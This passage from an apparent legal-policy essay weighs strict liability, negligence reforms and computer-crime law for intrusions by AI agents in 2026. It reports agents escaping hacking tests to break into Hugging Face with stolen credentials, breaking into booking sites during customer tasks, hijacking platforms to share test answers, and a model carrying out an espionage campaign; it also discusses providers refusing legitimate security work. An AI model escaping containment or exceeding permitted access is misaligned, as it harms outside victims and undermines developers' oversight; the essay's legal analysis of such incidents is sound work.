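Shavell (2018) accepts that strict liability alone gives the wrong result when an activity also benefits the community. In his example, a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings the community $1,000 of benefits, perhaps by employing people who would otherwise be out of work. The blasting company should pay the difference, $4,000. It raises its price by $5,000 under strict liability, which leads to too little blasting, and not at all under negligence, which leads to too much. Strict liability comes closer because the benefit is only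 a fifth of the harm.

In the AI example, the benefit exceeds the harm, so the provider should receive $0.2 million a year rather than pay. Under negligence, a careful provider pays nothing, which is much closer to that result than the $0.8 million it would pay under strict liability. Shavell concedes in a footnote that larger external benefits make negligence more attractive.

### Whether a useful activity should pay its way

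An English court gave the traditional answer in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a haystack. The court reasoned that if the owner's reward from such a machine wouldn't cover the damage, the machine was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". That is sensible if the owner's reward is a fair measure of the machine's worth, but in the AI example the provider earns only $0.5 million from agents that are worth $1.5 million to everyone combined.

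The provider may not have to stop, however, if the people who benefit are its own customers. It could raise its prices by a total of $0.3 million, and customers who gain $1 million beyond what they pay should be willing to accept that. Shavell explains that this works only partly, using the example of a railway that doesn't know how much each passenger values a journey. The railway can't charge each passenger accordingly, so some will stay at home when fares rise. A provider can still recover some of its damages from customers, but it can't recover any from strangers, so the objection is strongest where strangers benefit, as when somebody uses a model to find and fix a flaw in a program that millions of people run.

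Ramakrishnan offers vaccines as evidence that liability can drive valuable products off the market. He cites Nora Freeman Engstrom's finding that vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines won approval after legislators shielded manufacturers from lawsuits. Vaccines are a good comparison because they also protect unvaccinated people. But the American reform created a public scheme to compensate the injured, so it is a precedent for paying victims in another way rather than for making them prove negligence.

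Weil expects liability to lead mostly to safer products if providers can reduce the risks without losing much of the benefit. The research option in the earlier example supports this view, because a strictly liable provider would pay for the research and keep its agents online. The total gain, including outside benefits, would be $1.2 million, compared with $0.7 million under negligence, when the provider skips the research. Large outside benefits therefore favour negligence only if withdrawal is the provider's cheapest response to liability.

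Actual damages would also fall well short of the harm. On the earlier assumption that a victim can recover $50,000 of a $200,000 loss, the careful provider would owe $0.2 million a year, still earn $0.3 million and keep its agents running. Gaps in the law already subsidize providers in this way, whether or not their products benefit anyone else. For this reason, Weil objects to excusing developers from some of their costs, calling it a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy".

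### Why a subsidy may not stop refusals

Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and separately reward benefits to others. In the worked example, a $1 million subsidy for running the agents would be enough to keep them online. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies.

Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many uses. He also argues that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a model responds to a particular request. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests a month to find flaws in software. Defenders send 990 of them, and each answer is worth $100 to the people who use the software. Attackers send the other ten, and each answer lets them do $5,000 of damage. The provider earns $10 per answer and can't tell the two groups apart.

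If a provider answers everyone, including attackers, it earns $10,000 a month, attackers do $50,000 of damage and outsiders gain $99,000, so society is $59,000 better off. But a strictly liable provider would lose $40,000, so it refuses to answer. A grant of $99,000 a month wouldn't change this, because the provider could keep the grant and still avoid the $40,000 loss by refusing. The government would have to pay it more than $40 for each answer, and some of that money would reward answers to attackers.

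Ramakrishnan thinks legislators are unlikely to create such a finely targeted subsidy, and he isn't sure they should. He prefers negligence, under which the provider pays only if answering was unjustified. A court would still have to judge whether the benefits outweighed the risk, though it wouldn't need to put an exact figure on them. A jury may know no more than a subsidy office about how many requests come from defenders.

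Judges can also reject a whole category of negligence claims. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's supreme court held that employers had no duty to prevent workers from catching COVID-19 and infecting their families, partly because of the burden such a duty would place on the community. Ramakrishnan sees such rulings as a way to protect useful activities. A ruling that AI providers have no duty of care when their models answer security questions would encourage providers to allow those answers, but it would remove the legal reason to make sure they are given carefully.

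The provider's choice changes if it can tell defenders from attackers. Suppose identity checks cost $4 per request and keep out nine of the ten attackers. The provider then earns $9,910 from 991 answers, spends $4,000 on checks and owes $5,000 in damages. It would still make $910, so it would answer even under strict liability. The objection is therefore much weaker where such checks work.

Providers were already using such restrictions in 2026. Ramakrishnan describes a programme OpenAI introduced in February that lets people verify their identity if they want to use its models for risky security work, and lets companies request access for a whole team. Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including some that look after critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it passed questions on some topics to a weaker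 model because it feared misuse in areas such as cybersecurity.

These companies restricted access without being strictly liable for misuse, so strict liability would add to existing pressures. Restrictions can also shut out legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when it had to finish its investigation with an open-weight model. One company's experience isn't enough to tell how common such refusals are. But if stricter filters sent more defenders to open-weight models, those defenders would have good reason to support releasing more of them, which attackers could also use.

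### Where useful work and harm are hard to separate

The objection about lost benefits is strongest in the misuse case, because the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. If the provider can't tell which one is asking, it can reduce the harm only by giving up some of the benefit.

The provider of an open-weight model can't check users' identities after release. Open release does have benefits that are hard to charge for. Outside researchers can examine how the model works internally, which usually requires access to its weights, and a wider choice of models limits the power of a few large companies. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 statement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that security experts generally believe open security tools help defenders more than attackers, but he cautions that nobody has established whether this is also true of AI models.

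Strict liability could discourage smaller-scale sharing as well. Ramakrishnan imagines a provider that gives a university a copy of its model's weights to build a tool for diagnosing rare diseases. The university trains the tool carelessly, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If the provider had to pay for that mistake, it would have a reason not to share its next model, even with a careful university.

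Open release can also cause harm for which no provider would pay. Weil gives the example of an open model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which pressures an American competitor into taking less care and releasing a dangerous system. No court would hold the original provider liable for the resulting harm, so Weil thinks open release may need direct regulation. A complete comparison would count both the harms of openness and the benefits for which providers are not paid.

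Strict liability could either discourage or encourage the open release of models. If providers had to pay for every crime committed with an open model, few would publish a capable one. But victims often can't prove which open model an attacker used. In the earlier example, a host expected to pay $0.4 million a year, and an open release would raise the total harm to $2 million. The open release is cheaper for the provider if victims can trace less than a fifth of that harm to its model. Strict liability would therefore discourage providers from releasing models that leave recognisable traces, and might encourage them to release models that don't.

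The objection is weak in the testing case. Hacking tests benefit outsiders by helping providers choose safeguards, but breaking into Hugging Face added nothing to that benefit. A provider can keep the benefit and prevent such break-ins by properly isolating the test machines.

In the customer-task case, too, society loses nothing of value if agents stop breaking into booking systems. But a provider could overcorrect and train its agents to give up whenever a website behaves unexpectedly. Customers would notice and could switch to a competitor, so the provider has a commercial reason to limit the overcorrection. The objection is stronger if, as in the worked example, the provider can prevent some break-ins only by withdrawing the agents altogether.

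### How liability can discourage looking and reporting

Companies already have reasons not to study the dangers of their products too closely, since bad results can alarm customers and attract public scrutiny. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits give them another. A company's own tests can help a victim prove that the product caused the harm. They can also prove that the company knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Regulators can demand tests and reports from makers of cars and chemicals, and he thinks AI providers face less of this pressure.

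Strict liability can discourage a provider from searching for past intrusions and telling the victims. Suppose a provider's old test records contain three intrusions that nobody has noticed. Each cost a stranger $200,000, and finding them would let the provider prevent ten more, which would do $2 million of harm. If victims can trace one intrusion in ten by themselves, preventing those ten saves the provider an expected $200,000 in damages. But under strict liability, telling the three victims raises what it expects to owe them from $60,000 to $600,000. Searching and reporting therefore leaves the provider $340,000 worse off.

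The provider would save more by searching the records, fixing the fault and telling nobody. Liability therefore discourages reporting more than it discourages searching. But concealment is risky because a court might later order the provider to hand over its records. In this example, the provider would gain nothing from silence if courts awarded ten times the loss for every concealed intrusion that came to light. Such an award would include nine dollars of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation, which is close to the most that the Supreme Court usually allows. Deliberate concealment might be bad enough to justify it, and a legal duty to report incidents would make the concealment easier to prove.

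Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make the problem worse, because evidence that a company's product causes harm would cost the company more. This is true of a careful provider. Under negligence, it can tell the three victims what happened and owe them nothing, but under strict liability, telling them would cost it $600,000.

A careless provider, by contrast, owes the victims $600,000 under either rule. Under negligence, it also has a reason to hide its mistakes. Anthropic admitted that better checks would have helped reveal its problem sooner, and a victim's lawyer could use that admission as evidence of fault. In a strict liability case, the admission would matter mainly if the victim sought punitive damages.

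Compared with negligence, strict liability thus gives providers a stronger financial incentive to conceal an intrusion but a weaker one to conceal its cause. Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability would only partly remove the incentive to conceal the cause, since evidence of bad conduct can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. But a hacked company can't claim for pain and suffering, so strict liability might do more to encourage frank explanations of intrusions than of physical injuries.

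### What lawsuits and voluntary reports bring to light

*An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument that negligence suits bring more facts to light. Jacob and Shapira start by asking why doctors' organisations lobbied in the 1990s to replace negligence with strict liability in medical cases, even though this would have made it easier for patients to win. They argue that insurance pays a doctor's damages but can't repair a damaged reputation. Future patients learn from a finding of negligence that the doctor fell below the profession's standards, whereas a strict liability award shows them only that a treatment caused harm.

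Such information can become public even if a case never reaches a verdict. The Chicago Tribune won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008 for an investigation of dangerous baby products, including cribs and car seats. Its reporters drew on sworn testimony and documents from lawsuits that the manufacturers had settled.

Jacob and Shapira also warn that strict liability could damage reputations unfairly. If outsiders can judge surgeons only by how many patients they have harmed, the best surgeons may avoid the most vulnerable patients and leave them to colleagues with less reputation to lose. Similarly, if customers counted the intrusions by a provider's models without learning how they had occurred, a leading provider might stop offering its best models for security work. Defenders would then have to rely on companies that cared less about their reputations.

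Jacob and Shapira partly acknowledge the argument's limits. New information damages a company's reputation only if enough people hear about it, believe it and think it indicates how the company will behave.

The voluntary reports of 2026 are also evidence that the public can learn a great deal without negligence suits. Few lawsuits would have produced as much technical information as quickly as Anthropic's reports and METR's investigation at OpenAI did.

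Anthropic's reports are better evidence of voluntary disclosure than OpenAI's. OpenAI's role might have become public anyway, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server. Anthropic could probably have kept its intrusions secret, since the victims it managed to contact hadn't noticed them.

Meta and Google revealed less about their models' intrusions, and a court case could still uncover facts that they would rather not publish.

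It is also hard to know whether the more open companies would have been as frank under strict liability. They may have wanted to reassure customers and governments, or to warn competitors about a common danger. But their victims had weak legal claims, so the admissions were unlikely to cost them much in damages. If a new law made companies liable for investigation costs and stolen data, publishing the same reports would cost more. With fewer reports, companies might also search their own records less, since OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own.

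### Critics of wider liability

Ball (2025), in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, fears that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism to "a dramatic halt". He observes that COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile-phone towers and social media all have some legal protection from lawsuits, while software companies usually disclaim liability in their contracts. These examples are suggestive, but they don't prove that legal protection made the technologies succeed, because legislators may have protected some of them after they already looked valuable.

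Ball doesn't expect AI companies to keep this protection for long, and he isn't sure they should. He suggests shielding them from lawsuits if they accept a specialised regulator or follow the industry's best safety practices. He also proposes, more experimentally, that AI systems negotiate a contract for each business use that divides the risk between provider and customer. A provider might offer generous terms to a florist and stricter ones to a hospital. Providers that took part would be immune from tort claims.

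One reader replied that Ball had overlooked injured people who have no contract with the provider. This is a serious objection in hacking cases, because most victims have no such contract. Ball does say that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the provider and its customer would set the amount, and neither would have much reason to be generous. Legislators could set a minimum, but one high enough to deter intrusions would cost the provider about as much as the liability it was meant to replace.

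Some critics who want tighter AI regulation still oppose strict liability. They think it is unfair to make a company pay regardless of its precautions when nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. They would prefer clear, demanding duties for providers. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the owner of a hacked server had even less control over the model than the provider did.

These critics also doubt that strict liability has ever made a company give up a lucrative activity. That conflicts with Ball's warning. If providers won't abandon profitable products, strict liability will neither reduce dangerous activity much nor destroy many outside benefits. The history of vaccines suggests that some companies do withdraw, especially if the product earns them little compared with the damages they might owe. A leading AI provider is unlikely to give up its main products. It is more likely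 to refuse security work, which may bring in little income but expose it to large claims.

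## Negligence with an easier burden of proof

Courts could also deter AI intrusions by keeping the negligence rule but making it easier for victims to win. Ramakrishnan gives the fullest version of this proposal. He begins by noting that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

He favours building on negligence mainly because it is broad. The general duty to take reasonable care covers a provider's tests on its own premises, a model that thieves steal from its servers, an open release, and a copy lent to an unreliable partner, while the specialised doctrines each miss some of these. Negligence law can also take account of a model's benefits to outsiders, and it gives a provider close to insolvency a better reason to be careful. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, likewise opposes strict liability for all AI harm, because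 an AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than a demolition robot. He would reserve special legislation for activities that could cause a catastrophe.

### How a hacked company would sue today

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the provider owed it a duty of care and was careless, that the carelessness caused the loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, most civil lawsuits over intrusions like those of 2026 would probably depend on negligence. The hacked company might sue the provider, and so might its employees, customers and shareholders, some of whom might also sue the hacked company.

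The duty of care is clear if an agent wrecks a server, because everyone must take reasonable care not to damage other people's property, but there is usually no duty if the victim loses only money.

To decide whether a provider was careless, a court would ask what a reasonable provider would have done about the risks it could foresee. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a failure to follow the industry's usual safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness. If most providers disconnect their hacking tests from the internet, for example, a provider that doesn't will struggle to defend itself. Breaking a safety statute meant to protect people like the victim can be enough on its own to establish carelessness.

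OpenAI might argue that it could not have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, and New Vision's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes the escape as one the developers had not anticipated. But this argument would be weak if OpenAI knew before July about either of two earlier incidents. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the public interest group suing OpenAI alleges the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

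Each publicised intrusion makes the next one easier for every provider to foresee, but a provider could still argue that nobody could have predicted exactly how its agent would break in. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, rejects this defence because it puts responsibility in the wrong place. Negligence law generally requires only that the type of harm be foreseeable, and a break-in by a model trained to hack should meet that test. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is flexible. Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

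### The missing duty and the cost of proof

Even a victim with good evidence may have no claim. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black hole". In his example, a shop uses an AI system to detain suspected thieves, but the developer failed to test it properly and it locks in an innocent customer. A guard who did this deliberately would be liable for false imprisonment, but most courts recognise no duty to take care against imprisoning somebody by accident. The customer therefore gets nothing from the developer, which was only careless.

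The gap exists because tort law protects some interests mainly against deliberate wrongs. That works reasonably well when people commit the wrongs, since the victim can sue whoever acted deliberately. When an AI agent does the same thing, the victim can sue only companies and people who were, at worst, careless. A hacked company that has lost only staff time and confidentiality falls into this gap.

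The other obstacle is the cost of proving carelessness. Ramakrishnan expects most victims of an obvious malfunction to find enough evidence eventually, but they may need the provider's internal records and an expert to explain them. Many such experts work for the leading providers, used to work for them, or rely on them for access to models. Even METR employs people who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some victims will therefore accept a small settlement or never sue.

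### A duty based on what would be a crime for a person

Ramakrishnan's first reform would fill the gap in the provider's duties. A court would proceed in four steps:

1. It establishes what the agent did.
2. It asks whether a person who behaved in the same way would have committed a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud.
3. If so, it recognises that the provider had a duty to take care against creating or releasing an agent that does such things, even if the victim lost only money.
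4. The victim then has to prove that the provider was careless and that this caused the loss.

The fourth step distinguishes the reform from vicarious liability. The agent's conduct creates a duty, but a provider that took reasonable care owes no damages.

Ramakrishnan suggests that if a model repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, a court could borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. The database's owner could then recover the cost of investigating. The idea of judging agents by human law also appears in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which warns that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal for people.

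He proposes a duty to prevent financial loss that covers only what the provider's own agent does. He doesn't want a general duty, under which a programming teacher might face a lawsuit whenever a former pupil committed online fraud.

Ramakrishnan gives four reasons for courts to accept the new duty:

- Many leading developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. Victims did not rely on those promises, but he argues that governments obtained them partly on the public's behalf and may have regulated less because of them.
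- Courts have created new duties before when the law no longer matched ordinary ideas of right and wrong, as they did for invasions of privacy.
- Courts are more willing to protect people from financial loss when they depend heavily on somebody else's care.
- The developer made the agent, including its tendency to do wrong.

The third reason applies better to a person deceived by a chatbot than to a company that never dealt with the agent. The fourth is more useful in hacking cases and has some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). In that case, New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who committed the fraud, although the loss was purely financial. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee might commit fraud. A provider whose models have already broken out of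 tests has had a similar warning. However, a bank's responsibility for its staff is long established, and some judges would probably leave it to legislators to create a new duty for software.

The second step is difficult because hacking crimes usually require intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents don't have intentions the way people do. They want the law to use objective standards, so that companies can't escape liability on the grounds that their software had no guilty mind. Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose, in *The Phantom Agent*, a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

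The choice could decide a case over the intrusions in Anthropic's tests. As under vicarious liability, Anthropic could argue that the new duty never arose because the models believed the target was simulated. An objective test would avoid this problem because it would depend only on whether the agent entered a system without its owner's permission. Anthropic's instructions to the model would then matter at the fourth step, as evidence of whether the company had been careless.

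Ramakrishnan would consider narrower duties for other companies in the supply chain, such as outside testers. They might be liable only for gross negligence, and he suggests that non-profit testers might need complete immunity. Under this approach, a commercial firm like Irregular might not have to pay for harm caused by ordinary carelessness, but it would have to pay if it had ignored an obvious danger.

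### Inferring carelessness from the intrusion itself

Ramakrishnan's second reform builds on a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a flour dealer's premises and injured a man in the street below. He couldn't show what the dealer's staff had done wrong, but the court let him recover damages because barrels don't usually fall out of buildings unless somebody has been careless.

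Similarly, if an AI model had clearly malfunctioned, the victim could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. In the milder version of this rule, the jury may infer that the provider was careless but doesn't have to. In the stronger version, the provider loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. The difference matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the victim would then lose under the milder version and win under the stronger one.

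An older test for *res ipsa loquitur* requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks such control is a poor indicator of whether an AI provider was careless. He prefers the Third Restatement's test, which requires the accident to be of a type that ordinarily happens because companies like the defendant have been negligent. An agent's escape from a badly isolated test environment fits this standard well. An escape through an unknown flaw fits less well, because it could also happen to a careful provider.

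Courts would also have to define a malfunction. Ramakrishnan offers three possible definitions:

- The model did something that would be seriously unlawful for a person.
- It violated a clear expectation of safety held by its users or by outsiders.
- It did something that its provider specifically intended it not to do.

He would also accept leaving the term undefined at first, as courts once did with "defect" in product liability. The second definition seems best for hacking, because a company with no part in a provider's test can clearly expect the test not to reach its servers, whatever the model inferred.

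The two reforms work better together than separately. In the earlier hypothetical, an intrusion cost the victim $200,000, of which existing law lets the victim recover $50,000. Suppose the new duty lets the victim also recover the $90,000 spent on investigation, proving carelessness costs $80,000, which the malfunction rule saves, and the rest of the lawsuit costs $40,000.

| Law (hypothetical) | Damages | Cost of suing | Victim's net gain |
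|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rules | $50,000 | $120,000 | −$70,000 |
| New duty only | $140,000 | $120,000 | +$20,000 |
| Malfunction rule only | $50,000 | $40,000 | +$10,000 |
| Both reforms | $140,000 | $40,000 | +$100,000 |

Even these figures assume the victim is certain to win. If its chance were 70%, it would on average lose money under either reform alone but gain $58,000 under both.

The new duty could also change what the provider does. In the worked example, damages of $50,000 per intrusion were too low to make a negligent provider buy the $1 million safeguard. At $140,000 for each of its ten yearly intrusions, the provider would owe $1.4 million without the safeguard, so it would buy one. Strict liability with the same damages would not make the provider buy the safeguard, because it prevents only six of the ten intrusions and would save the provider $840,000.

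### What the reforms would do in the four cases

| Case | Would the new duty apply? | Could a jury infer carelessness from the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yes, at least under an objective test | Usually, because careful isolation prevents most escapes |
| Customer task | Yes, if the break-in would be unlawful for a person | Usually, unless the customer asked for it |
| Misuse | Only if the model itself took part in the attack | Rarely, because the model was doing what its user wanted |
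| Open-weight | Yes, if the original model behaved this way | Only if nobody had removed its safeguards |

In the testing case, the reforms would help victims most with purely financial losses. Many of them already have good evidence of carelessness, because providers have published their mistakes.

The malfunction rule's value is clearer in the customer-task case. A website owner cannot know how a provider trained its agent or what warnings it received. But if the agent broke in while doing an ordinary task, the owner could reach a jury with little more than a record of what happened. The provider could then produce evidence of its precautions, or show that the customer had told the agent to ignore the website's rules.

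The reforms would do much less about misuse. Teaching someone to program is legal for a human, so the new duty would not apply if a model taught someone who later used the skill to steal. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude itself carried out much of the attack, which gives the victims a better argument. But the attackers had lied to Claude about their purpose, so the victims would probably still need to show that the company had missed signs of an attack.

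A provider could breach the new duty by releasing an open-weight model without testing it, because the duty covers the release itself. However, if someone later retrained the model to hack, its behaviour would be weak evidence of how carefully the provider had made it. The victim would have to prove that the provider should have expected the retraining and withheld the model.

### How close this comes to strict liability

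Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for clear malfunctions, perhaps as part of product liability. Strict liability would compensate victims more reliably and give solvent providers a stronger reason to take precautions. His main reservations concern insolvent providers and models that nobody has sold or distributed.

Strict liability and negligence with an easier burden of proof often lead to the same result. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Most of the judges on California's supreme court upheld her award because the jury could infer negligence. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but would have held the company strictly liable, partly because an injured person can hardly know how a factory works. Ramakrishnan thinks a clear AI malfunction is such good evidence of negligence that strict liability would seldom hold a careful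 provider liable.

If he is right, the choice matters little for most malfunctions, but it does matter for the careful provider in the worked example, which takes its agents offline under strict liability. If juries wrongly infer carelessness in 30% of cases against it, and courts award the full loss in those cases, the provider expects to pay $240,000 of the $800,000 loss from its remaining intrusions. That is less than the agents' $500,000 profit, so it keeps them running.

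Suppose that another $100,000 of research would cut the four intrusions to one, as in the earlier example. The research would reduce the provider's expected damages from $240,000 to $60,000, so it is worth doing. It would remain worth doing as long as juries found against the provider in more than about 17% of cases, well below the earlier threshold of 62.5% for withdrawing the agents. Even an unreliable inference can therefore encourage precautions that courts can't see, without making providers withdraw useful agents.

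The remaining difference between the two rules is therefore greatest when nobody knows how to prevent the harm, which is the situation that most concerns Weil. Strict liability gives the better result there if the agents bring little benefit to outsiders.

### California's AB 316 and professional standards

California has already made a more modest change. Under its Assembly Bill 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by claiming that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group suing OpenAI relies on this law to stop the company from blaming its agents.

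AB 316 stops a provider from defending itself by saying that the AI acted on its own, but it doesn't make the provider liable. According to the Independent Tribune, a company can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility. In a negligence case, it can also argue that it took reasonable care. The law would be most useful against a provider that admitted its safeguards were poor but blamed the agent's own decision. It doesn't create a duty to prevent purely financial losses.

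Two other scholars cited by Ramakrishnan, Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, suggest changing how courts measure care by holding AI developers to a professional standard, as courts do with doctors. Expert witnesses would explain how a competent developer would have tested or monitored the model. Courts would then pay more attention to the people who made the model and the procedures they followed, which Choi thinks product liability tends to neglect. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey would use negligence for some AI harms, and product liability, strict liability or no liability for others.

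A professional standard could be too lenient while the profession is so young. Courts often let doctors' customary practice define reasonable care, but medicine has long training, licensing and thousands of independent practitioners. Only a few companies build the most capable models. If they all tested too little, none of them would be negligent under a standard based on their customary practice.

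Ordinary negligence law is stricter about this. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

### Slow courts and difficult evidence

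Advocates of strict liability object that the law of negligence will always lag behind AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that a final judgment can come years or decades after a victim sues. Most cases settle, so they produce no ruling for other companies to follow. A decision in 2030 about the tests of July 2026 would give providers little guidance on how to isolate their 2030 models.

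Strict liability cases can take just as long, but a provider wouldn't need a ruling on each precaution to know that it would have to pay. The malfunction rule offers some of the same certainty, because a provider would know in advance that a break-in could lead to a jury trial. It still couldn't be sure which precautions the jury would accept.

Critics also doubt that juries can judge frontier research. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin predicted costly disputes over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures" in automated vehicles. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates. Courts don't need to trace a model's internal calculations, just as they don't need neuroscience to judge a careless driver.

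His answer is convincing when the alleged mistake is an open internet connection or an ignored warning, but less so when the dispute is about how a provider should have trained its model. The malfunction rule helps the victim reach the jury, but the provider can then call its own engineers to testify that they did everything possible. The victim may need an expert to rebut them, and so may pay much of the $80,000 the rule was supposed to save.

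A jury's task would be easier if it could compare providers with each other instead of inventing a standard for frontier research. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted and that might have prevented the catastrophe. But the penalty would do nothing about dangers that no provider had yet learned to prevent.

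Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from rogue agents. The malfunction rule only partly answers this question, because the victim still bears the loss when a jury accepts the provider's evidence of care. If juries routinely reject such evidence simply because an intrusion happened, providers will face something close to strict liability, but without knowing in advance when they will have to pay.

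## Computer-crime law and lawsuits by governments

The United States already punishes hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 statute. The CFAA also lets victims sue for the cost of investigating an intrusion, so it could fill one of the main gaps in tort law. But it is aimed at people who intend to break in, and no employee is known to have intended that in the testing incidents of 2026. The states that acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack have relied mainly on consumer-protection and nuisance law, which depend less on intent.

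### What the federal hacking statute forbids

The CFAA covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Five of its offences could apply to an intrusion by an AI agent.

| Offence | What the defendant must have intended or known | What must result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Intended to enter without authorisation | The defendant obtained information |
| Computer fraud | Knew the entry was unauthorised and intended to defraud | The defendant obtained something of value |
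| Sending harmful code | Knowingly sent the code and intended to cause damage | Damage |
| Reckless damage | Intended to enter without authorisation, and was reckless about damage | Damage |
| Damage and loss | Intended to enter without authorisation | Damage and financial loss, even if the defendant was careful |

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant didn't violate the CFAA when he looked up a licence plate in return for money, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, so his corrupt purpose didn't matter. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and exploited software flaws at Hugging Face, which is a much clearer case of unauthorised access.

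The CFAA may not cover some other intrusions. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court in California concluded that the CFAA probably doesn't forbid copying web pages that anyone can view without a password. Some of the pages Claude reached required no login, so Anthropic could argue that accessing them was not unauthorised.

A customer's permission doesn't always protect the company running an agent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA by using its customers' Facebook accounts, with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. A gym that told a provider to keep its agents off the booking site could make a similar argument.

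### Whose intention counts

A company has no intentions of its own, so federal courts look at what its employees did and intended. Under *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company can be guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of his work and at least partly for the company's benefit. OpenAI's employees told the agents to attack practice machines, which the company had a right to attack, but didn't tell them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

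A prosecutor could argue that the agents' intentions should count as OpenAI's. No court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an August 2026 legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Judges usually resolve serious doubts about what a criminal statute means in the defendant's favour, so a criminal trial would be a poor place to test that argument.

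Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors might rely on the offence of reckless damage instead. A provider that switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some route to the internet may be consciously disregarding a known risk. But recklessness is enough only for the *damage*. The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intended the unauthorised entry, so the offence is a poor fit for a provider that never meant to break into a system.

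Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor quoted by the news agency AFP, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He thinks a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. His definition is stricter than the usual one, which requires only knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Under his definition, a testing case might become criminal if a provider knew that its agents entered strangers' computers almost every time it ran a certain test, but ran the test again anyway. A jury could then more easily infer that the provider intended the next entry.

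Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons whenever they decide to remove a safeguard, because a documented risk assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness. Such records may also encourage better decisions. But they can prove that the provider knew about a danger, which, as with punitive damages, gives it a reason not to investigate such dangers.

### How far the Morris worm is a precedent

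The best-known CFAA case about a program that did more than its author intended is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how poor network security was. The worm guessed passwords and exploited flaws in common programs, including one that handled email.

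Morris meant the worm to spread without attracting attention, so he programmed it to check each computer for an existing copy. Administrators could have kept the worm out by setting their computers to report a copy falsely, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He had underestimated how often the worm would make these checks, and the extra copies slowed or crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with it cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

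Morris argued that he had never intended to do damage. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute then required him to intend only the unauthorised access. He also pointed out that he had accounts at several of the universities. The court replied that he had used the email program and another program to break in, not for their intended function. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

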